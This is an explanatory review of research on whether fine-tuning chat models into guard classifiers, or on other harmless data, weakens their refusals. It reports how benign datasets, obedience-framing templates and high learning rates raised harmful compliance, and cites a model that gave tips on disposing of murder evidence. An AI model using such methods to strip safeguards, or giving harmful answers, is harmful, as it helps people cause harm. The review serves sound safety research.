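# Does fine-tuning a model into a safety classifier weaken its own refusal behavior?

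## Refusal, guard models and what fine-tuning changes

A guard model is a language model that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use guards to check what users ask, what the chatbot answers, or both. Developers usually start with a chat model that already refuses, meaning that it declines requests it judges harmful. They then fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialized set of examples until it gives labels reliably. Labeling doesn't require the model to refuse, and fine-tuning can disrupt the weights that produce refusals.

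The evidence so far suggests that training a model on labels does limited damage to its refusals. In the closest direct test, OpenAI compared its gpt-oss-safeguard guards with the chat models they came from and found mostly small differences in how often they give harmful answers, though the guards did worse by a larger margin in some categories. Other kinds of fine-tuning are riskier. Chat models can lose a good part of their refusals when fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless questions and answers, or even on school mathematics, and so can finished guards if they are fine-tuned again. Few researchers have measured the same model before and after it became a guard, so much of the argument relies on results from these other kinds of fine-tuning.

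### How a chat model learns to refuse

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), IBM's account of its own guard models, gives a mild example of a harmful request: "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?" The phone's owner might ask this too.

A language model begins as a base model, trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A base model has no consistent habit of refusing. Given the phone question, it may answer, add more questions of the same kind, or continue as though the line came from a web forum.

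Models learn to refuse during safety training, which usually has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example conversations, including some that pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, and adjust the model's weights to make those replies more probable. In preference training, they compare two replies to the same prompt, mark the better one, and train the model to favor it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a separate model to score replies, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the marked pairs directly. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a study of how later training undoes refusals, starts with a chat model trained to refuse, which follows ordinary instructions and gives almost no harmful answers on a test set. Some developers add adversarial training, which *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists among the ways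 to make a model harder to manipulate.

A model's refusals come from the same network as everything else it does, so safety training leaves no separate part that a developer could lock before fine-tuning further. To refuse the phone question, the model needs some harm recognition, the ability to tell harmful content from harmless content, and it must then decline. A guard needs only the recognition, so it matters a good deal for guards whether recognizing harm and refusing it are the same ability.

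### How developers make a guard

Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern that most later guards follow. Each training example in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) contains a set of guidelines with numbered categories of violation, a statement of whose messages to assess, a conversation, and the output format. In the paper's illustration, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct output is "safe" if the task is to assess the user, but "unsafe", followed by the code for criminal planning, if the task is to assess the assistant. An output that gives only a verdict is a label reply, which neither refuses nor complies.

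The training itself is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, write down the loss for a guard that also spells out its reasoning. With the reasoning taken out, what remains is the loss for a plain guard:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,s,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\log P_\theta(y \mid I, x, s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $I$ for the instruction with its policy, $x$ for the user's prompt, $s$ for the chatbot's reply (empty when the guard assesses only the prompt), and $y$ for the correct label. The average is over the training set $\mathcal{D}$. Suppose the correct label for the phone question is "Yes, harmful" and the model gives that label a probability of 0.6. The loss on this example is $-\ln 0.6$, about 0.51. Training raises the probability, and once it reaches 0.99 the loss is about 0.01 and the example has little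 further effect on the weights.

The model learns to write only the label, which is to the left of the bar in the formula. The harmful prompt $x$ and the reply $s$, to the right of the bar, are input. A guard can therefore read thousands of harmful answers in training without ever being rewarded for producing one. The loss also doesn't reward or punish refusing a user's direct request, so any change in refusals is a side effect.

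This makes guard training an odd case of benign fine-tuning, which usually means further training on data that contain no harmful answers and serve no harmful purpose. Most research on benign fine-tuning uses either instruction-following or task-specific data. Instruction-following data pair open-ended requests with full, helpful answers; the Alpaca set is the standard example. Task-specific data have short answers that a program can check, such as true/false or multiple choice. A guard's training set has similar outputs to task-specific data, but its inputs resemble neither kind because so many of them are harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* counts data as benign only if they contain no harmful content and no demonstrations of refusal, and a typical guard's training set would fail at least the first condition.

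The amount of training a guard gets also varies. Inan and colleagues had 13,997 labelled prompts and responses and trained on three quarters of them for about one pass. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes a set of more than 1.19 million samples, over a hundred times as many as Inan and colleagues trained on. Guards also differ in what they learn to write. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) train theirs to give a label and then an explanation, with a second term in the loss that is summed over the words of the explanation. Results from a guard trained to answer "Yes" or "No" may not hold for one trained to write explanations.

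A developer can apply this loss through full fine-tuning, which lets every weight change, or through LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose product is multiplied by a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning can change about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) used rank 8 in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* when they fine-tuned finished guards a second time.

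The practical difference is that a developer can remove the adapter and get the original chat model back, including its refusals. While the adapter is attached, its small size doesn't guarantee that those refusals are preserved. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially reduced the safety of two chat models. This shows that a LoRA adapter can do harm, but because the models were learning arithmetic, it leaves open whether a guard model's adapter does.

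### One request in three settings

Much of the confusion about guard models and refusal comes from asking the same question in different chat templates. A chat template is the fixed set of role markers and instructions that every chat model expects around a prompt, and guard models have their own templates.

Suppose first that someone sends the phone question to the original chat model in its usual template. The model treats it as an attempt to open another person's phone and refuses, in the ordinary sense of declining to help.

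Now the same question goes to the guard made from that model, in the guard's template. Padhi and colleagues print theirs in full. It tells the model that it is a safety agent, gives the phone question between markers as the user's message, defines the risk, and asks whether the message is harmful, with "Yes" and "No" as the only permitted answers. A working guard answers "Yes". It has not refused anything. In the arrangement that Huang and colleagues call hard gating, the surrounding software reads the label and sends the user a fixed refusal, which the guard did not write. (Some guards, Qwen3Guard among them, also report whether a chatbot's reply was a refusal. That is a label about another model's behaviour and has no bearing on whether the guard itself would refuse.)

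In the third setting, the guard receives the question in an ordinary chat template, with no policy and no request for a label. For Granite Guardian, this only removes the safety instruction from the prompt, because Padhi and colleagues kept the chat template of the model they started from and put the whole instruction inside the user's message. The guard's training did not cover this case. There are four possible outcomes.

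| Outcome | What the guard might write | Counts as a refusal? | Counts as a harmful answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A sentence declining to help with someone else's phone | Yes | No |
| Label reply | "Yes", or "unsafe" | No | No |
| Incoherent text | Broken or off-topic sentences | No | No |
| Harmful compliance | A usable method for finding the code | No | Yes |

Two measures summarize such tests. The refusal rate is the share of harmful test prompts that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share that draw a harmful answer, as judged by a person or another model. A chat model mostly either declines or helps, so its two rates add up to roughly 100%, but a guard's two rates can be completely unrelated.

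Suppose a chat model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and gives harmful answers to the other 10. Its developer fine-tunes it into a guard, sends the same prompts in a chat template, and counts 20 refusals. The refusal rate is 20% regardless of what replaced the 70 lost refusals, but the model's safety depends on what did. If the guard now answers those 70 prompts with labels, the attack success rate is still 10%, and the guard has only narrowed to its classification task. If it produces incoherent text, the rate is also 10%, though the model is now useless for conversation. If it gives harmful answers, the rate is 80%, and anyone with access to the guard has an unsafe chatbot.

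Published refusal rates for guard models can be hard to interpret. Hossain and colleagues sent 20 harmful prompts to an unmodified Llama Guard 3 8B and sorted the outputs by keywords. They counted one output (5%) as a refusal, one (5%) as compliance and 18 (90%) as "ambiguous", meaning neither. Llama Guard was probably answering with labels, as it is designed to do. Elsewhere in the study, they take a fully ambiguous result as a sign that a guard has collapsed into incoherence, but that is very unlikely for a working guard that has not been modified. The 90% figure cannot settle the question because their categories do not separate labels from incoherent text.

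Counting keywords is a poor way to detect refusals, even in ordinary chatbots. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested several detection methods against human annotations. A keyword list reached an F1 score of 66.3 out of 100, while GPT-4 reached 92.4. F1 combines the share of true refusals a method catches with the share of its detections that are correct.

Even a better grader needs categories that fit a guard model's output. To measure attack success, Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 sort replies into compliance and refusal. Those categories suit the chatbots they were testing, but a guard's bare "unsafe" fits neither, so the grader would have to misclassify it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counts a reply as passing if it contains nothing unsafe under the relevant policy, so a refusal, a label or a string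 of nonsense would pass. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model didn't give harmful answers, but little evidence of how often it refused.

The wrong prompt format can by itself invalidate a test of a guard model. In its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI tells developers to put the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the content to be judged in the user message. The model's answer can be as short as a single 0 or 1. Both messages go inside a format called harmony. OpenAI trained the guards on this format and warns in the model card that they will not work correctly in any other. A tester who uses a generic format may get incoherent text and blame the guard's training for it.

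### Which guards had refusals to lose

To tell whether fine-tuning reduced a guard model's refusals, we need to compare the guard with the checkpoint, or saved version of a model's weights, that it was trained from. Not all guard models start from the same checkpoint. The ShieldGemma Team at Google reports the one it used in *ShieldGemma* (2024).

| Guard | Starting checkpoint | Chat model at the start? | Source |
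|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Llama 2 7B | Not stated | Inan and colleagues |
| WildGuard (2024) | Mistral 7B v0.3 | No, by its name | Rao and colleagues |
| ShieldGemma (2024) | Gemma 2 instruction-tuned, 2B, 9B and 27B | Yes | *ShieldGemma* |
| Granite Guardian (2024) | Granite 3.0 instruct, 2B and 8B | Yes | Padhi and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) | gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Yes | OpenAI |
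| Qwen3Guard-Gen (2025) | Qwen3 instruction-tuned, 0.6B, 4B and 8B | Yes | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |

"Base model" can mean a model with no chat training or whichever model a developer started from. OpenAI's model card lists gpt-oss-120b as the base model of its larger guard, although gpt-oss-120b is a chat model with its own refusal behavior. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that tests many guards, lists Llama 3.1 as the base model of Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama 4 as the base model of Llama Guard 4, but doesn't specify which model in each family Meta used.

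WildGuard is the clearest case of a guard that began without safety training. Rao and colleagues name the plain Mistral checkpoint as their starting model, and they include "Instruct" in the name when they mean a Mistral chat model, as in their list of the models that wrote their sample replies. Such a base model has little refusal behavior to lose, so if WildGuard fails to refuse the phone question in a chat template, its guard training is probably not the cause. Hossain and colleagues counted 7 refusals when they gave the released WildGuard their 20 prompts, but we can't tell from that number alone whether guard training raised or lowered the rate. That would require testing the original Mistral model on the same 20 prompts.

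Developers have a reason to build a guard from a chat model. Padhi and colleagues tried the base and instruct versions of Granite 3.0, and the instruct version made the better guard. They suspect that safety training had already taught it to tell desirable outputs from undesirable ones. If they are right, the models that make the best guards also have the most refusal behavior to lose.

### The main positions

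One position is that refusal erodes, because many kinds of harmless fine-tuning have weakened it in chat models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) both report this pattern in reviewing earlier work. A second position is that refusal largely survives, because a model that learns to write "unsafe" gets no practice in answering requests. A third is that the question is unimportant for a model used only as a guard. OpenAI considers resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) less important in gpt-oss-safeguard than in models that users talk to, because it recommends the guard models for internal use only.

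## The case that any narrow fine-tuning weakens refusal

Safety training comes after a model has learned to answer almost anything, and it adds a tendency to decline some requests without removing the ability to fulfill them. People who expect fine-tuning to erode refusal think of this tendency as a thin layer. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), a study of which training examples do the most damage, summarizes research finding that refusal seems to depend mostly on the first few words of a reply and on a small share of the weights, and that models tend to slip back toward what they learned before safety training.

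When a developer fine-tunes a model on a new task, the loss measures only how well the model does that task, not whether it still refuses. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) describes safety and the new task as two jobs that a model learns one after the other, with ordinary fine-tuning minimizing the loss only on the second. If learning the new task changes the weights behind refusal, nothing in the training corrects the change. This reasoning doesn't depend on the new data being harmful or the new answers being long, so if it is sound, fine-tuning a model into a safety classifier should weaken its refusals too.

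### Harmless instructions, harmful answers

The best-known evidence comes from *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned two chat models that had previously refused nearly every harmful request, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on ordinary instruction-following data. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The "harmfulness rate", a strict version of the attack success rate, counts only replies that scored 5.

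The models were fine-tuned on Alpaca and on a similar dataset called Dolly. Llama was also fine-tuned on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to answer questions about images. Each model went through each of its datasets once.

| Training data | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% |
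| Dolly | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | 18.8% |

A single model's starting rate varies slightly between training sets because each set came with its own system prompt, which Qi and colleagues used both before and after fine-tuning.

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama gave fully harmful answers to about 53 of 330 test prompts, up from one. That is a serious increase, though most prompts still didn't produce a fully harmful answer. Deliberately harmful training data did far more damage with far fewer examples, and this result led Qi and colleagues to conclude that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

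Qi and colleagues followed Meta's recommended recipe for Llama, so careless settings don't explain the losses on harmless data. A higher learning rate (which makes each update to the weights larger) or fewer examples per update generally increased the harm. Extra passes through Alpaca did not reliably increase it. They suspect that a model trained for too long on the same examples also gets worse at answering harmful requests. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories after training on harmless data, so an average over all 11 categories can hide a larger loss in a few.

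*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* repeated this kind of experiment with more attention to chance. The researchers trained a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on Alpaca and Dolly, ran each combination with five random seeds, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They tested with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests with its own grader. Harmful answers increased substantially in every combination. The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but it links to checkpoints without "Instruct" in their names. If the researchers used those checkpoints, the models had little safety training to lose.

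In a follow-up experiment, they had the Llama model write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on those answers. The increase in harm was much smaller, and after one pass through the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer than before. Fine-tuning itself therefore can't account for most of the damage, which seems to come from how the new answers differ from what the model would have written anyway. It's hard to say what this implies for guards. A capable chat model given a policy and a message can often choose the right label without further training, so part of a guard's training data may resemble its own answers, but none of these experiments tests that.

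The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and its harmfulness score fell. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after training. Results from closed models may therefore reflect the company's precautions as much as the effect of the fine-tuning data.

Instruction-following data resemble a guard's training data less than anything else researchers have tried, so the erosion case needs evidence of similar damage from narrower tasks. In *RefusalGuard*, training on mathematics reduced safety, though less than training on harmful data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless training of models that take audio input suppressed refusal but preserved the detection of harm. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also places the damage on the output side of the model. Developers could easily miss this pattern in a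 guard, because its labels could stay accurate while its refusals disappeared, and the benchmarks they use for guards measure only the labels.

### Sentiment labels

Alssum and colleagues included a classification task, which makes their study a closer comparison. They started with the plain Llama 2 7B and safety-trained it on 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the result on one of three tasks: GSM8K, Python programming, or SST2, in which the model labels sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. They averaged attack success over three sets of harmful prompts, with Llama Guard 3 8B as the grader.

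The rate was 66.0% after fine-tuning on mathematics, 46.4% after programming and 6.2% after sentiment labels. The mathematics and sentiment runs both used 5,000 examples and the same settings, so the choice of task alone made a tenfold difference.

Some of the 6.2% may predate the sentiment training, but the model's original rate was probably low. Alssum and colleagues also tried six training methods meant to protect refusals, and models trained on SST2 with these methods ended between 0.2% and 2.2%. If the original rate was in that range, sentiment training added roughly four to six percentage points. This estimate is rough because some of the six methods have the model rehearse refusals during training, which may have pushed the rate below where it started.

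As the thin-layer argument predicts, harmful answers seem to have become somewhat more common, even though labeling movie reviews has nothing to do with safety. But the increase was small, and the model's safety training consisted of 10,000 examples. Commercial chat models have usually had a good deal more, so their refusal behavior may be harder to weaken.

Alssum and colleagues also replaced a minority of the sentiment examples with harmful requests and harmful answers. The attack success rate then reached 78.3%, even though the model still learned to classify reviews about as accurately as before. Learning a classification task therefore doesn't protect a model from the effect of harmful data in the same training set. A guard's training is different, though, because the harmful answers are only part of its input and it doesn't learn to write them.

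### Requests in four forms

In *Multitask Mayhem*, Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) tested whether a fine-tuned model might keep refusing harmful requests in one form but not in another. They fine-tuned six models on about 1,000 harmless examples of a single task: summarizing scientific papers, writing code, translating French or classifying the sentiment of stock-market news. Their 205 harmful prompts came in four forms, asking for open-ended writing, code, a translation or a "classification". GPT-4o judged only whether the model had answered or refused.

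These are the shares of harmful prompts that each model answered before and after it learned to classify sentiment:

| Model | Writing | Code | Translation | "Classification" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% → 0% | 12% → 6% | 91.8% → 89.8% | 51.8% → 53.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% → 0% | 8% → 4% | 14.3% → 6.1% | 23.2% → 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 0% | 39.2% → 37.3% | 29.4% → 68.6% | 80.4% → 87.3% |
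| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0% → 0% | 5.8% → 9.8% | 18.4% → 14.3% | 21.8% → 32.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0% → 0% | 56.8% → 47.0% | 24.4% → 48.9% | 61.8% → 89.1% |
| Phi-3 mini | 0% → 4% | 10% → 16% | 61.2% → 100% | 23.6% → 74.5% |

Sentiment training had almost no effect on refusal of the writing prompts, which are the most like an ordinary test of refusal. Five models still refused all 50, and Phi-3 answered two. With only 50 prompts, a model that answers none could still have a true answer rate of up to about 6%. On the code prompts, refusal changed in both directions, and four of the six models refused slightly more than before. Training on code had a much larger effect, raising the share of harmful code requests that Llama 2 answered from 5.8% to 92.1%.

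Translation shows large increases for three models and small decreases for the others. Only the last column shows an increase for every model. That increase is a single prompt for GPT-4o-mini but about 51 percentage points for Phi-3.

### Is it a failure to classify harmful text?

The prompts behind that last column are multiple-choice questions rather than requests for a moderation label, so the results may not apply to guards, even though guards classify harmful text. One prompt asks whether the best way to forge documents is to make them yourself or go to a professional. Another has the model choose whether men or women "are always too sensitive about things". Jan and colleagues told the grader to count any answer, even an incorrect or irrelevant one.

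A model that picks "go to a professional" has answered a question it should probably have declined, but it has given the user nothing that the user didn't type. Choosing "women" in the second question does a different kind of harm, because it endorses a stereotype. Neither case resembles a moderator asking whether a message is hateful. Identifying a hateful message is useful, and a model that refused to look at it would make a poor guard. Translation can also be useful, since a moderator who doesn't read French may need an accurate English version of an abusive post.

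Answering a request to classify harmful text is a safety failure only when the options are themselves harmful and the model has to adopt one. Jan and colleagues mostly measured mild cases of this failure. The likeliest explanation is that training models to pick a category made them pick an option more readily, and a guard would probably behave the same way. This is a loss of refusal under the definition used here, but it is much less serious than the harmful compliance that Qi and colleagues counted after training on Alpaca.

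### Learning rates and weak starting points

The most recent evidence that fine-tuning erodes safety comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*. They mainly propose a way to select safety examples to mix into training, but they begin with a preliminary study of how task-specific data affect safety. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 on seven tasks, once with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and once with 2 × 10⁻⁴.

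Before fine-tuning, Qwen gave harmful answers to 9.5% of the harmful prompts in DirectHarm4, Llama to 12.75% and Mistral to 65.5%. Fine-tuning made Mistral substantially less safe even at the lower learning rate. At the higher rate, all three models lost more safety on most tasks.

The higher learning rate also improved accuracy on most of the tasks. A developer who chooses settings by task performance alone will therefore tend to choose those that weaken safety most, and won't see the loss in the accuracy figures. A guard developer who tunes for accurate labels has the same incentive. Zhang and colleagues present their result as a challenge to Eiras and colleagues, who concluded that well-meaning users are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident through task-specific training. Zhang's group suggests that such studies used safer models and lower learning rates.

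Three of the seven tasks have the model choose among fixed options, though none of the seven is moderation or sentiment classification. The three are HellaSwag (the best ending for a passage), WinoGrande (commonsense puzzles) and MedQA (medical exam questions). The attack success rates after training at the higher learning rate, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, were as follows.

| Task | What the model learns to produce | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
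|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Solution to a math problem | 31.0% | 15.6% | 90.3% |
| MATH | Solution to a math problem | 15.5% | 21.1% | 84.3% |
| Magicoder | Code | 28.5% | 20.7% | 81.9% |
| DocBlocks | Chinese translation | 14.0% | 16.9% | 67.5% |
| HellaSwag | Choice of option | 21.4% | 20.5% | 75.6% |
| WinoGrande | Choice of option | 16.5% | 21.1% | 77.1% |
| MedQA | Choice of option | 14.9% | 17.5% | 74.6% |

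The starting rates cover DirectHarm4 alone, so they shouldn't be subtracted from these figures, but comparing the tasks with one another is fair. For Llama, the three option tasks average 17.6% and the other four 22.2%. For Mistral, the averages are 75.8% and 81.0%. For Qwen, the option tasks are slightly worse, at 19.7% against 18.6%. On these numbers, short answers gave a model little or no protection. This is hard to reconcile with the tenfold gap that Alssum and colleagues found between sentiment labels and mathematics.

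### When the grader misreads a one-word reply

Alssum and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both relied on Llama Guard 3 8B to decide which replies were harmful, but there is now good reason to distrust it on very short replies. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models, two Llama and two Qwen, on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 questions from four safety benchmarks. Two of the datasets have very short outputs. In ARC the model answers a school science question with a single letter, and in BoolQ it reads a passage and answers "True" or "False". GSM8K answers, by comparison, average 288 tokens (words or pieces of words). BoolQ is about the closest task in these studies to a guard's, since the model reads a text and returns one of two verdicts.

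Models trained on ARC or BoolQ often kept answering in the dataset's style, whatever the question. For example, a Llama model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE" to a safety prompt requesting a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder. Llama Guard marked the reply as unsafe, so it counted as harmful compliance even though it gave no help with destroying evidence.

Such errors can change a study's headline result. These are the shares of replies that Llama Guard marked as unsafe, taken from the version of each model that was most accurate at its new task:

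| Model | Original | After ARC | After BoolQ | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 10.7% | 17.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.5% | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 48.7% | 5.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8% | 35.8% | 7.1% | 7.0% |

The ARC column is misleading without the outputs, because it suggests that training on science quizzes destroyed the safety of both Qwen models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the outputs of one such Qwen3 4B model were largely single characters, many of which Llama Guard had labeled unsafe. The BoolQ column, where the same 4B model appears five times safer than the original, may be just as misleading.

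This weakness matters more for guards than for most fine-tuned models because it affects the kind of training that guards receive. The rates Zhang and colleagues report for HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MedQA don't separate one-letter replies from harmful answers, and neither does the 6.2% for SST2. The true harm could be lower in all these cases, but the loss of refusals could be larger than the rates suggest, since a reply of "positive" isn't a refusal either.

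Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend that researchers also report perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to another language model. In their Qwen3 4B results, the versions with the least natural replies also tended to get the worst harm scores. They also propose rewriting the safety questions in the format of the fine-tuning task. That could expose real problems, since recent work they cite found that harmful requests posed as forced choices systematically got past refusals. It would also make Jan and colleagues' multiple-choice prompts more useful, as a test of models whose normal output is a choice.

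Safety measures can disagree even when a model's replies are fluent. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on questions from another benchmark, BeaverTails. For models trained on Alpaca, the SORRY-Bench grader generally marked a larger share of replies as complying with the request than Llama Guard marked as harmful. For the smallest Llama model, the two rates sometimes moved in opposite directions as training continued.

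Chance adds more uncertainty. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a Llama model trained on Dolly for four passes fulfilled from 73% to 82% of the unsafe requests, depending only on the random seed and the randomness of its replies. Rates near zero usually vary less, but this nine-point range is larger than the whole increase that sentiment training seems to have caused in Alssum and colleagues' model.

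Two similar studies of fine-tuning on GSM8K measured very different rates of harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues and Vishnubhotla and colleagues each trained a Llama chat model with 8 billion weights, using LoRA and the same learning rate, and graded the answers with Llama Guard 3. One team measured 31.0% harmful answers and the other 6.9%. They used different Llama versions and test prompts. Zhang and colleagues also trained for only one pass through the data, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained for up to five and noticed that harm generally rose in the first two passes and then declined. They can't yet explain the decline, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that harm stayed level or kept rising. If the early peak is real, a developer who stops after one pass may be releasing the model when it is most harmful.

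### What survives

The results on instruction-following data are the most reliable. Models trained on Alpaca or Dolly write full sentences, so graders have a real answer to judge, and the increase in compliance appears with both GPT-4 and the SORRY-Bench grader. Some evidence also comes from a separate Google tool, which rated the Dolly-trained Mistral model's text as more toxic than before when the model complied with requests for hate speech, although the Llama model's text changed little.

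Fine-tuning on mathematics or code can weaken refusal too, but the size of the effect is unclear, and it doesn't always occur. Qwen3 4B's rate of harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, in a task where the outputs are long enough to grade. This is a counterexample to the claim that any narrow fine-tuning weakens refusal. A more defensible claim is that fine-tuning does nothing to protect refusal, and that a model with weak refusals or a high learning rate is more likely to lose them.

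For classification, the evidence of harm is weak. Measured harm rose slightly after training on SST2, but the measure is unreliable for one-word replies. Jan and colleagues' models became more willing to answer multiple-choice questions, but nearly all of them still refused every open-ended request. These experiments used movie reviews and stock-market news, so they didn't test the feature of guard training that seems most likely to weaken refusal, which is that the training set is full of requests the model has learned to refuse, each paired with a correct output that isn't a refusal. The guard's template tells the model to judge the request instead of answering it. That may be enough to keep the training from affecting how the model refuses in chat, but experiments on sentiment data can't show whether it is.

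## The case that training a model to give labels leaves its safety intact

The opposing argument is based on what fine-tuning trains a model to do. Fine-tuning on Alpaca trains it to carry out requests at length. Answers average 676 tokens in the version of Alpaca that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, compared with about four in BoolQ. In one BoolQ example, the model is given a passage on the geography of Egypt and asked whether the country borders both the Red Sea and the Mediterranean. The correct answer is "True". Training on thousands of these examples makes a model better at reading a passage and choosing a word. It doesn't train the model to do what people ask, so there is no obvious reason for the model to become more likely to help with a harmful request.

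Some researchers go further and argue that learning to judge harm makes a model safer. If they are right, training a model as a guard should make it safer, since judging harm is most of what a guard learns. The evidence for both arguments is weaker than it first appears, mainly because a model can keep good safety scores after it has stopped refusing harmful requests.

### Training on questions with checkable answers

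Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I Do (Safely)*, asked whether an ordinary user could accidentally make a chat model harmful by training it on task-specific data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat separately on seven datasets, with one pass through each. They used two versions of BoolQ, one with only true-or-false answers and one with explanations. They then tested each model on two sets of harmful prompts, Harmful Instructions and Harmful Questions, and used a HarmBench classifier to identify harmful replies. The original model gave harmful answers to none of the Harmful Instructions and 19% of the Harmful Questions.

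With the usual prompt format for each dataset, every fine-tuned model stayed at 0% on Harmful Instructions and ended slightly below 19% on Harmful Questions.

The researchers also tried to make the same datasets dangerous without adding harmful content. In one version, a second language model rewrote each question as a command and each answer as a full sentence. For example, a multiple-choice question about baking cookies became an instruction to choose the correct completion, and the answer "D" became a sentence about pans going into the oven, followed by "D". The last column below gives the results for that version.

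| Dataset | Task | Task accuracy, before → after (usual format) | Harmful Questions (usual format) | Harmful Instructions (rewritten as commands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, answer only | True or false | 0.9% → 32.9% | 17% | 5.8% |
| BoolQ, with explanation | True or false | 0.1% → 64.2% | 17% | 14.6% |
| GSM8K | Math problems | 19.1% → 30.0% | 17% | 2.1% |
| HellaSwag | Sentence completion | 26.9% → 93.6% | 18% | 5.2% |
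| MMLU | Multiple choice | 44.9% → 55.0% | 16% | 13.1% |
| OpenBookQA | Sentence completion | 55.8% → 72.6% | 15% | 13.3% |
| PIQA | Sentence completion | 69.9% → 81.2% | 14% | 64.4% |
| WinoGrande | Sentence completion | 50.9% → 52.0% | 15% | 39.0% |

The PIQA row best supports the argument about obedience. About 16,000 examples in the usual format left the model at 0% on Harmful Instructions. Roughly 160 of them (1%), rewritten as commands, raised it to 64.4%. The questions, learning rate and number of passes were the same, so the form of the examples probably explains most of the difference. The effect was much smaller for other datasets, and I would not expect commands alone to make a rewritten dataset dangerous.

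Short answers may not be what protects a model. GSM8K's answers are worked solutions, often hundreds of tokens long, yet the model trained on them in the usual format also stayed at 0%. The wording around an example seems to matter as much as its length. When Eiras and colleagues instead put each question and answer inside a template that cast the model as an "absolutely obedient agent", the GSM8K model gave harmful answers to 45.4% of the Harmful Instructions. None of these experiments used a template like a guard model's, which is very different from one that asks for obedience.

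Two other models had similar results on PIQA. GPT-3.5 went from 0% to 0.19% (one prompt in 520) on Harmful Instructions with the usual format, and to 29.4% when the examples were rewritten as commands. Llama 3 8B stayed at 0% on Harmful Instructions and fell from 17% to 0% on Harmful Questions.

### Low harm without refusal

None of this shows that the models still refused, because a model that answered "True" to all 520 Harmful Instructions should also score 0%. Eiras and colleagues counted refusals only on 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo.

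The murder example from Vishnubhotla and colleagues shows how much the measures of refusal and harmfulness can differ. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B opened its reply with a refusal but then gave tips on cleaning and disposing of the clothes. After fine-tuning, it answered "FALSE", which is less harmful but isn't a refusal.

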